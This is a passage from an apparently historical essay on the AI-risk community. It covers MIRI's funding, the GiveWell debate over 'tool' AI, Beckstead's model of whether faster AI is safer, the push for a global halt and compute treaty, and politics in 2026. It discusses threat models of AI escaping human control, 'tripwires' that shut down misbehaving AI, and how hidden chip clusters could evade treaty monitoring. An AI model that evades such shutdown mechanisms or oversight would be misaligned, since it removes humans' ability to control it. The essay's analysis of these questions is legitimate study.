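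However, the statements of purpose from the tax filings, as quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, never mention speed. From 2000 to 2006 the purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2010 the institute added supporting other researchers and improving humanity's chance of surviving new technologies. In 2013 it adopted the broader aim of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and said it would build such an intelligence only "as necessary". The stated purpose therefore shifted mainly from building a safe AI to making sure that AI turns out well, whoever builds it.

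MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, still gives the 2013 aim, although by then MIRI was campaigning to halt the development of more capable AI. The aim is broad enough to cover either policy, so it is weak evidence of which one a donor wanted.

### Who gave, and how much

Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations in the winter of 2005–2006. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–2011. The institute discovered in 2009 that a former contractor had stolen $118,803.

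Yudkowsky was right that a few rich people would provide most of the money, but it came slowly. These yearly averages use the figures in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*:

| Years | Income per year | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | $1.2 million | $1.0 million |
| 2013–2016 | $1.7 million | $1.3 million |
| 2017–2020 | $6.1 million | $4.9 million |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million |
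| 2022–2024 | $1.8 million | $6.2 million |

Over these 15 years the organization spent $53 million, about half the minimum Yudkowsky had expected the Singularity to cost.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists 12 donors who have each given at least $500,000. They include the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Vitalik Buterin (co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum), and three anonymous investors in Ethereum's currency. Open Philanthropy had given more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That is nearly a quarter of MIRI's income since 2010.

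The early community clearly influenced Tallinn's gifts, since the institute had alerted him to the danger of AI. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first come across it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel about a scientifically minded Harry Potter. There is no comparable statement about what persuaded Thiel. He had many interests in future technology, including research on ageing, and could have supported the institute for its optimism as much as for its warnings.

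### GiveWell's doubts

The Singularity Institute was hard for GiveWell to evaluate, because nobody could test whether its work would make a superintelligence safe until one existed. When Holden Karnofsky asked Tallinn in May 2011 what the institute had produced, Tallinn said that he knew little about its research and that its main contribution was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to develop practical tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI that behaved unexpectedly. Although he was a donor, he also thought it had enough money for what it was doing.

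Karnofsky compared designing such tools in 2011 to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn compared it to looking for a cure for one's own terminal disease, where starting too early is still better than doing nothing. As a test, Karnofsky suggested that if the institute understood AI unusually well, it should be able to make something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. Tallinn answered that nobody would require a cure for a fatal disease to have commercial uses too. This is a fair defence of the goal, but it gave Karnofsky no way to tell whether the institute was making progress towards it.

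In the emails that followed, Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about an AI that would work like Google Maps. It would predict the results of many possible actions and report the best one, and a person would decide whether to follow the advice. Karnofsky thought people might well build this kind of AI first. The main danger would then be a greedy or malicious user, he argued, and research on giving machines benevolent goals would not help. Tallinn replied that it would be easy to add a program that queried the system and carried out its advice.

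Evidence has since appeared for both Karnofsky's view and Tallinn's. Chatbots first became popular as advisers, much as Karnofsky expected. But within months of ChatGPT's release, programmers were running language models in the kind of loop Tallinn described, and companies now sell agents that act for their users. Karnofsky was wrong about how people would create very capable programs. He pointed out that programmers had written the best chess programs themselves, and that no program had taught itself from the rules alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did that and beat the leading chess program.

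### The 2012 critique and the replies

Karnofsky published his conclusions on LessWrong in May 2012, in a long post called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He made three main objections to its view of AI:

- An AI built to maximize a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because even a carefully checked theory might contain a mistake.
- The institute had neglected "tool" AI, his name for the kind that works like Google Maps.
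- Its picture of the future needed many separate things to be true, so it was less likely than it seemed.

He also doubted that the institute was the right group for the job. It had few endorsements from recognized experts and few achievements that outsiders could judge, and it seemed too confident in its members' rationality. He did not accept that a small chance of preventing extinction was enough to justify a donation, and GiveWell did not recommend the institute.

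Muehlhauser, replying for the institute, accepted much of the criticism of how it had been run and listed improvements it had made or planned. Yudkowsky answered the point about tool AI by arguing that a superhuman adviser's plan could be too complicated for a person to check, and that the adviser would need to know what people care about to decide which consequences to mention. He concluded that people would still need experts in Friendliness. This is a good reply where the advice is too complex to verify, but it doesn't show that the institute's staff were the right experts, which was the more important question for a donor.

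Contributions rose despite the critique, from $664,000 in 2011 to $1.0 million in 2012 and $1.3 million in 2013, according to ProPublica. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

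### A model in which faster AI was safer

Open Philanthropy wanted to know which technologies it should help to speed up. In 2015 Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, tried to answer that question for AI in a post for the organization, *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*. The post is directly linked to the early debates: its title comes from Bostrom's principle, and Beckstead thanked Bostrom, Drexler, Sandberg, Shulman, Armstrong and Muehlhauser for comments.

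Beckstead took his figures from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. That left 14 points for everything else. He spread those 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that a safe advanced AI would end all the other risks. Each year by which AI came sooner would then remove:

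14 ÷ 85 = 0.165 percentage points of risk

If AI arrives sooner, there is also less time to prepare. In Beckstead's example, 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year of research would therefore add an average of 0.125 percentage points to that risk. This is less than 0.165 points, so speeding up AI would slightly reduce the total risk of extinction.

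The margin is small, so modest changes to the inputs reverse the answer. If researchers could halve the risk in 15 years instead of 20, each lost year would add 0.167 percentage points and delay would be slightly safer. The same happens if the risk from AI starts at 7% instead of 5%, because each lost year then adds 0.175 points.

Beckstead also calculated how much the risk from AI would have to rise to cancel the benefit of one year. In his example it rises by 2.5% of its starting value for each lost year of research, and the last column below applies that figure to his results:

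| Risk from AI compared with all other risks together | Rise that cancels one year's benefit | Safer course if the rise is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 11.8% | Faster |
| Three tenths | 3.9% | Faster |
| Equal | 1.2% | Slower |
| Three times as large | 0.4% | Slower |
| Ten times | 0.1% | Slower |

People who think AI is the greatest danger should therefore usually want to slow it down, and those who fear other things more should want to speed it up. The early lists had divided in much the same way. The choice still depended heavily on nanotechnology, because the median survey participant thought nanotechnological weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction, at 5% each. Without those 5 points, developing AI a year sooner would remove only about 0.106 points of other risk while adding 0.125 points of AI risk, so Beckstead's example would favour delay.

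Beckstead had little confidence in the survey and thought its participants were probably unusually worried. He also pointed out that risks are not spread evenly over time. If AI was due in 2050 and advanced nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology, because AI would already come first. He concluded that the overall effect of speed was unclear.

The study gave Open Philanthropy no strong reason to speed AI up or slow it down. Funding safety research was an easier decision, because the research should reduce the risk however fast AI develops, unless it also speeds up AI or makes people overconfident.

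### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

Elon Musk had already paid for safety research on a larger scale. In January 2015, five months after recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before. The first round of grants, about $7 million, went to 37 projects. Most were at universities, but they also included a new research centre under Bostrom ($1.5 million) and a project at MIRI ($250,000). Given the timing and the recipients, the early community's ideas very likely shaped this gift. The same fears also led Musk to help start OpenAI later in 2015.

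Open Philanthropy also supported research and building. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, although its technical advisers were unimpressed by the research they reviewed. It wrote on the grant page that there was a "strong chance" of renewal. In 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million, after an outside machine learning researcher strongly praised one of MIRI's newer results.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, spread over three years. This was nearly three times MIRI's total income from 2010 to 2016. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money, since OpenAI already had large pledges from other donors. Karnofsky would join the board and help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI might become one of the leading developers of advanced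 AI, so influence there could be valuable.

The reasoning resembles the argument for careful builders, except that Open Philanthropy was buying a say in a laboratory that would exist anyway. The early community, which Karnofsky had argued with for years, did much to shape Open Philanthropy's fear of AI. But Open Philanthropy could have formed the plan to influence a powerful organization from inside without that community, because investors and foundations often do this. Personal ties may also have mattered. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

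The money mattered more than Open Philanthropy had expected. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations, nearly a quarter of it from this grant. The grant therefore probably helped OpenAI grow, as well as giving Karnofsky a voice there.

The effect of that voice is harder to judge. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 and when it created a company that investors could fund in 2019. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. A board seat gave safety-minded people a vote, but not enough power to prevail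 over the employees and investors that OpenAI's success had attracted.

### Giving in 2025 and 2026

Technical research attracted some of the largest announced sums. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI aligned with its makers' intentions. Open Philanthropy's interest in the subject goes back to Bostrom and the 2015 study. A government could fund research on the security of a powerful new technology without that history, although the British fund's subject is close to what Yudkowsky named Friendly AI.

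Policy work now costs as much as research. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports American candidates who favour AI regulation. Plausible reasons include Anthropic's fears about AI and its commercial interest in rules that would also bind its competitors. Opponents of strict regulation had more money. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025.

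The Future of Life Institute pays for policy work and public campaigns, including a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It took in $21.3 million in 2024 and spent $17.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The spending figure covers all its work, so it is an upper limit on what the institute spent that year opposing superintelligence.

MIRI is the clearest case of money moving from building AI to trying to stop it, but not all of its donors chose that change. Between 2022 and 2024, it spent $18.7 million and took in $5.3 million. It covered most of the difference with savings from 2021, when one anonymous investor gave it about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency. The gift later helped pay for MIRI's campaign, but it doesn't show that the donor wanted a halt, because MIRI was mainly a research organization in 2021.

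At the end of 2024 MIRI had $15.2 million left, enough for a little over two years at that year's rate of spending. In December 2025 it began its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, agreed to match the first $1.6 million. Donors knew they were supporting a campaign for a halt, so the early community's fears shaped these gifts. Tallinn had also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, so he helped fund both the development of frontier AI and the campaign to stop it.

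MIRI also lists a new anonymous Ethereum investor who gave at least $500,000 in 2026, more than Yudkowsky's three-year budget for starting work on the Singularity.

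## From rejecting a halt to asking for one

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that a ban on AI would do more harm than good, because it would fail and leave the technology to the least careful developers. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, asked governments to impose one worldwide, and MIRI's donors now fund work toward that policy. By then he had almost no hope that anyone would make AI safe in time, and the public had taken the danger more seriously than he expected. The best models also needed huge numbers of specialized chips, which are much easier to find than a hacker's computer in a basement.

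### Two decades of little interest in slowing down

Few people in the community proposed slowing AI down between 2001 and 2022. Shulman wrote about arms control in 2009, and in 2011 Wei Dai suggested trying to delay all significant AI projects until cloning or embryo selection had produced a generation of exceptionally able safety researchers, but neither idea led to a campaign.

For a long time, MIRI put more hope in AI itself than in a worldwide agreement, because an agreement seemed so hard to reach and enforce. Its researchers discussed building a limited AI that would do one job and so end the danger from other people's AIs. Their usual example of such a job was to "burn all the GPUs", the graphics processors on which companies train AI. This would also have been a halt, but one enforced by an AI, as in Goertzel's plan for an AI Nanny.

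In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) objected that people would start building new processors the next day. He also thought MIRI's original plan to build a Friendly AI had been a mistake even if the technical problem was easy, because a small team working quickly and in secret cannot trust its own checks. Some cryptographic systems with published security proofs have failed years later because an assumption was wrong, even though rivals had every reason to look for errors. One commenter replied that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, a group with a real solution might be right to go first.

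### Katja Grace's essay

On 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay on why people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Grace (2022) complained of a double standard in which people had spent more than a decade trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine but considered it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people.

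Grace had collected their reasons over several months of conversations. Some thought a careful country would lose the race to a careless one, or that regulators would not understand AI well enough to write good rules. Others feared that asking for slower progress would betray their friends at AI companies. She suspected some also hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age.

She answered that people often hold back valuable technologies. The United States banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have avoided cloning humans, even though they signed no treaty about it. She pointed out that bad regulation usually slows things down, so regulators who want delay need less expertise than those who want to steer a technology.

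These examples show that restraint is common, but the vaccine case shows how much harm it can do. Few of the technologies on her list would have given one country a decisive advantage over another. Nuclear weapons would, and countries have shown only partial restraint with them.

Grace also questioned whether AI was a race at all. In her example, building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a chance *p* that both sides lose 10 units instead. The value to one side is then:

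| | Its rival builds | Its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| It does not | −10 | 0 |

If *p* is below 45%, each side should build regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each should do the same as the other. Above 90%, neither should build even if its rival does. Grace worked out only the case of 50% and stressed that she had made up the payoffs. But the example shows why people who agree on the payoffs can disagree about racing if their estimates of *p* differ. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky sees nothing to gain from racing.

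In another of Grace's models, a side should put all its effort into safety even when its rival puts everything into speed, because half of the safety work also protects the rival's AI. Legg had assumed in 2008 that a group that did not finish first would hardly matter. Grace's result depends on the rival using the other side's safety work, which she assumed it would.

Her footnotes include a passage Yudkowsky had written that June: "We can't just 'decide not to build AGI' because GPUs are everywhere". He argued that if the leading companies held back, weaker ones would catch up within a few years, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. Within a year he was asking for something close to such a halt.

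### From a six-month pause to "Shut it Down"

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The early community's influence on the letter is fairly clear, since Tallinn had co-founded the institute and the letter's notes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The letter also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, which had worried members of the early lists much less. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded xAI the same month.

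Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

MIRI changed its priorities the same year, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why in January 2024. Soares had already written in 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". GPT-4 was more capable than some of the staff had expected. Politicians and the public had also responded better than MIRI had predicted. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely AI was to cause a doomsday. Bourgon still thought a political solution was very unlikely, but he thought every other plan was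 even less likely to work.

Lisa Thiergart, who was also at MIRI, disagreed. She thought research was still what the organization did best and expected more from influencing laboratories and scientific advisers than from seeking major regulation within three years. In the comments, a reader argued that hard scientific problems often look hopeless until somebody finds the right concept, as Einstein did with relativity, and that very few people had tried original approaches to AI safety. A defender of the new policy admitted that their support for government intervention depended heavily on the premise that researchers would not solve the problem in time.

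That premise does most of the work, as Yudkowsky's own arithmetic from June 2001 shows. He had given an attempt to slow AI down a 5% chance of success. Suppose that going ahead carries a 95% risk and that a failed ban raises it to 97%. With the same 5% chance of success, the average risk of trying is:

0.95 × 97% = 92%

The ban is now worth attempting even though it will almost certainly fail. But someone who puts the risk of going ahead at 20%, and the risk after a failed ban at 30%, should support a ban only if governments have more than a one in three chance of enforcing it.

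In May 2024 MIRI said its objective was to "Shut it Down". It asked governments to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if governments later decided to. It also planned a short book for the general public. MIRI still hoped that smarter-than-human AI would eventually be built, and wrote that never building it would be tragic.

### The book and its treaty

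Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's online supplement, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, rejects Yudkowsky's old assumption that it matters who leads, because nobody knows how to give an AI the values they intend: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." That conclusion follows if every developer is almost certain to fail, but if a careful developer has even a modestly better chance than a careless one, it still matters who leads.

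The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Others had drafted something similar two years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a limit on computing power above which nobody could develop AI, and a lower one above which states would regulate it. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, revised the book's draft for MIRI. The main rules, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains them, are:

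- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who uses more than 10²² must report the training and accept monitoring.
- Owners must move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that would make training much cheaper, AI chips much better or cheating easier to hide.
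- If sanctions and other measures fail, states may attack facilities that are developing superintelligence.

The limits are strict. GPT-4 took more than ten times the permitted amount in 2023, and by 2025 about 30 models had done so.

The book's draft treaty gave control to a new international agency with a 15-member council that decides mostly by majority. The November version starts with the United States and China, whose representatives must decide unanimously. That makes it easier for each to sign, but both must approve surprise inspections, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would still watch each other with satellites and spies, and either could withdraw with 12 months' notice.

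### Can anyone enforce a halt?

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that if AI were banned, a single hacker would eventually be able to build it. So far, the most advanced AI has become harder for small groups to build, because leading models need enormous data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies supply the chips for them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building or, if necessary, stop production.

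Existing chips are a harder problem. Of about 20 million AI chips worldwide, researchers could trace nearly 16 million to the companies that own them, and perhaps a million remain unaccounted for. Inspectors would have to find any large group that its owner failed to declare. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is usually recognizable in satellite images. In one test, a program found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four below it.

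The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each cluster would need for a forbidden training run if its chips worked at full speed. Real training would take at least twice as long. The limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations are the strictest and loosest in the proposals they compared.

| Hidden H100 chips | Chance of discovery | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
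|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low: they fit in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Low: the cooling looks like a hotel's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | High, unless the owner disguises the site | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | High, though a disguise might still work | 3 hours | 4 months |

A small hidden site could thus break MIRI's limit quickly, but the resulting model would be weaker than GPT-4. If a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ operations, a cheat would need many years or a site that is hard to hide. On these figures, the United States and China could probably enforce a halt today if both wanted to. Outsiders can already estimate the size of large sites in China. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest (*Our latest work*).

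Smuggling is a reason for caution. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At the price implied by MIRI's figures, that would buy about 96,000 H100s, almost enough for the largest site in the table. But the United States was enforcing its export controls without China's help, and under a treaty both countries would be looking for smuggled chips.

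The greater difficulty is that a fixed limit becomes less useful every year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year, which reflects both cheaper chips and better software. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level was falling about threefold a year.

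Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations when a treaty begins. If that requirement fell threefold each year, it would reach 10²⁴ after a little over six years, and 10,000 hidden chips could then train the system in 28 hours instead of three years. If the requirement fell as fast as the cost of running models has, the same thousandfold drop would take less than three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the treaty's limit on training compute, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

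According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. Existing models would therefore be very hard to recall after a treaty. This doesn't show that people could train a frontier model at home, because developers usually train these models on much larger machines.

A halt would slow these trends by stopping the large experiments that produce many of the improvements. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban the research behind the improvements, and this ban is the part of the treaty that addresses the 2001 objection. This research is harder to police than chips because people can develop an algorithm on a small computer, and existing AI agents can help them.

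In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models the same problem for two rival countries. The trailing country advances partly by copying the leader and has less to copy as it catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. This weakens the old claim that whoever pauses will soon lose. But if computing power keeps growing during an agreed pause, a country that cheats can reach the old frontier faster, and its rival has less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, the agreement holds for just under 19 months, though control of chip production should extend that.

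The required length of the halt therefore matters a great deal. MIRI asked for "a very long time" in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), and Yudkowsky and Soares want more intelligent humans, perhaps genetically engineered, to solve the safety problem first. Children engineered this way would take about 20 years to grow up. If the computing power needed for training fell threefold every year until then, it would shrink by a factor of 3.5 billion, and one H100 could match a training run that now takes 10²⁴ operations in less than a second. The trend would surely slow before then, but a 20-year halt would still have to stop research as well as control hardware, and nobody has shown how to do that. The 2001 argument may therefore still hold over the next few decades, even though it is wrong about the next few years.

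### Accelerationists

Bostrom objects to a long halt because people now alive would die waiting. Other opponents think that trying to slow technology down is wrong in principle. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began online in 2022 with a group of mostly pseudonymous writers. They argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture more energy, and that people should help this process along. One founder, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the movement a more practical argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and that such deaths were "a form of murder".

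The movement closely resembles the early Extropians, and Andreessen's argument is almost the same as Max More's against Bill Joy. The resemblance doesn't show that More influenced Andreessen. The argument is a serious one because delaying a cure does kill people, but it leaves out how many people a failed launch would kill, which Bostrom at least tries to count.

Vitalik Buterin, one of MIRI's donors, replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with a position he called d/acc. The *d* stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential, the last being the word Bostrom had used for the same basic idea. Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, so that keeping the world safe would not require a central authority. He estimated the risk of extinction from AI at about 10%.

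Yudkowsky argued in 1999 that defences against nanotechnology would always lose to weapons. The same worry applies to superintelligence, which might find a way around any defence people could build. Buterin took this worry seriously, and in January 2025 he suggested that, if other measures were not enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. His proposal uses many of the same mechanisms as MIRI's off-switch, but he wanted a short pause and MIRI wants an indefinite one.

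### The Extropians debate again

On 9 January 2026, More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More met online to argue about AI, as they had on the Extropians list more than 25 years earlier. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the recording. The article supports rapid AI development, admits to taking sides, and attributes several arguments only to "other participants".

Not using AGI is dangerous, More warned, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI could help prevent it. He had made much the same argument against Joy in 2000, when AI seemed a distant prospect to him. By 2026 he was treating AI as a possible cure for aging.

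Yudkowsky's position had changed the most. In 2000 he wanted supporters to evade any regulation of AI, by moving to another country if necessary. In 2026 he wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if it meant a conventional war. He said that nobody can inspect how language models reach their answers, so a superintelligence built the same way would kill everyone.

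His attitude to force has changed less than his view of what it should be used against. In 1999 he thought that a company with nanotechnology should conquer the world to keep others from getting it. He has also reversed the order in which he wants technologies to arrive. In 1999 he told den Otter that AI had to come before uploading, but he now thinks people should become more intelligent before they try to make a superintelligence safe. According to Mindplex, he was sceptical of a proposal at the meeting that people should merge with AI or use it to enhance their own minds.

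Sandberg's position is harder to compare, because the account includes little of what he argued individually. He and Yudkowsky each said they might have invented the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips. Around 1999 Sandberg doubted that technology advanced in sudden jumps. That fits the view of the other participants in 2026, who preferred several imperfect layers of protection to a demand for perfect safety. Layers work well when there is time to repair them after a failure, so this disagreement also depends on the older one about the speed of takeoff.

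Vita-More, a designer who was promoting a concept for an upgraded human body around 2000, said that the four speakers were good people who had known each other for decades, and "We're not aligned." Mindplex's author took this as evidence that people can live with some misalignment between themselves and AI. But the four speakers have roughly equal power, and Yudkowsky worries about a mind that could ignore everyone else.

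Some other arguments in the debate also repeated old ones. One side observed that the intelligence needed to destroy the world keeps falling. Yudkowsky had said the same in 2001 about the intelligence needed to build an AI. The other side proposed a "technological immune system" of vaccines and defensive software, similar to the active shields that Foresight Institute members had hoped for.

### Politics in late 2026

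On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would turn part of the campaign's demand into American law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The United States would also seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

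The bill's definition of superintelligence has two parts. One covers AI able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The book's draft treaty similarly defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The similarity suggests the sponsors or their advisers knew the treaty, but doesn't prove it. The other part of the bill's definition covers any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This is closer to what the early lists meant by AGI, and it might already apply to the best models.

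Sanders also used the community's central argument, telling the Associated Press that a superintelligence could act independently of human control (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill for similar reasons. One of them, Swante Scholz, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of current development.

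Other motives concerned jobs and wealth. The announcement opened with a promise to stop "AI oligarchs", according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that both sponsors had warned of mass job losses, that Casar wanted Democrats to become "AI populists", and that recent cyberattacks by AI prompted the bill. Sanders had earlier been the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on new data centres. The libertarians on the Extropians list would have had little sympathy for any of this. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

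On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments are voluntary, so it cannot force any company to stop or slow down. A week earlier, Cappelletti had reported that Trump was resisting calls for greater government oversight, which put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk.

Trump's resistance to oversight is a simpler explanation for why the accord is voluntary than anything on the mailing lists, although the accord's name uses one of the early community's favourite words and Yudkowsky also preferred informal pressure to government rules in 2001.

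The public was uneasy about AI before the campaign for a halt began. In 2022 Grace found signs of substantial but not overwhelming concern in American surveys. She also quoted a British survey in which only two of eight common visions of AI's effects made people more excited than concerned. The respondents felt they had no control over how AI developed, and some blamed the power of companies or governments. That complaint is closer to Sanders's attack on oligarchs than to Yudkowsky's fear of extinction.
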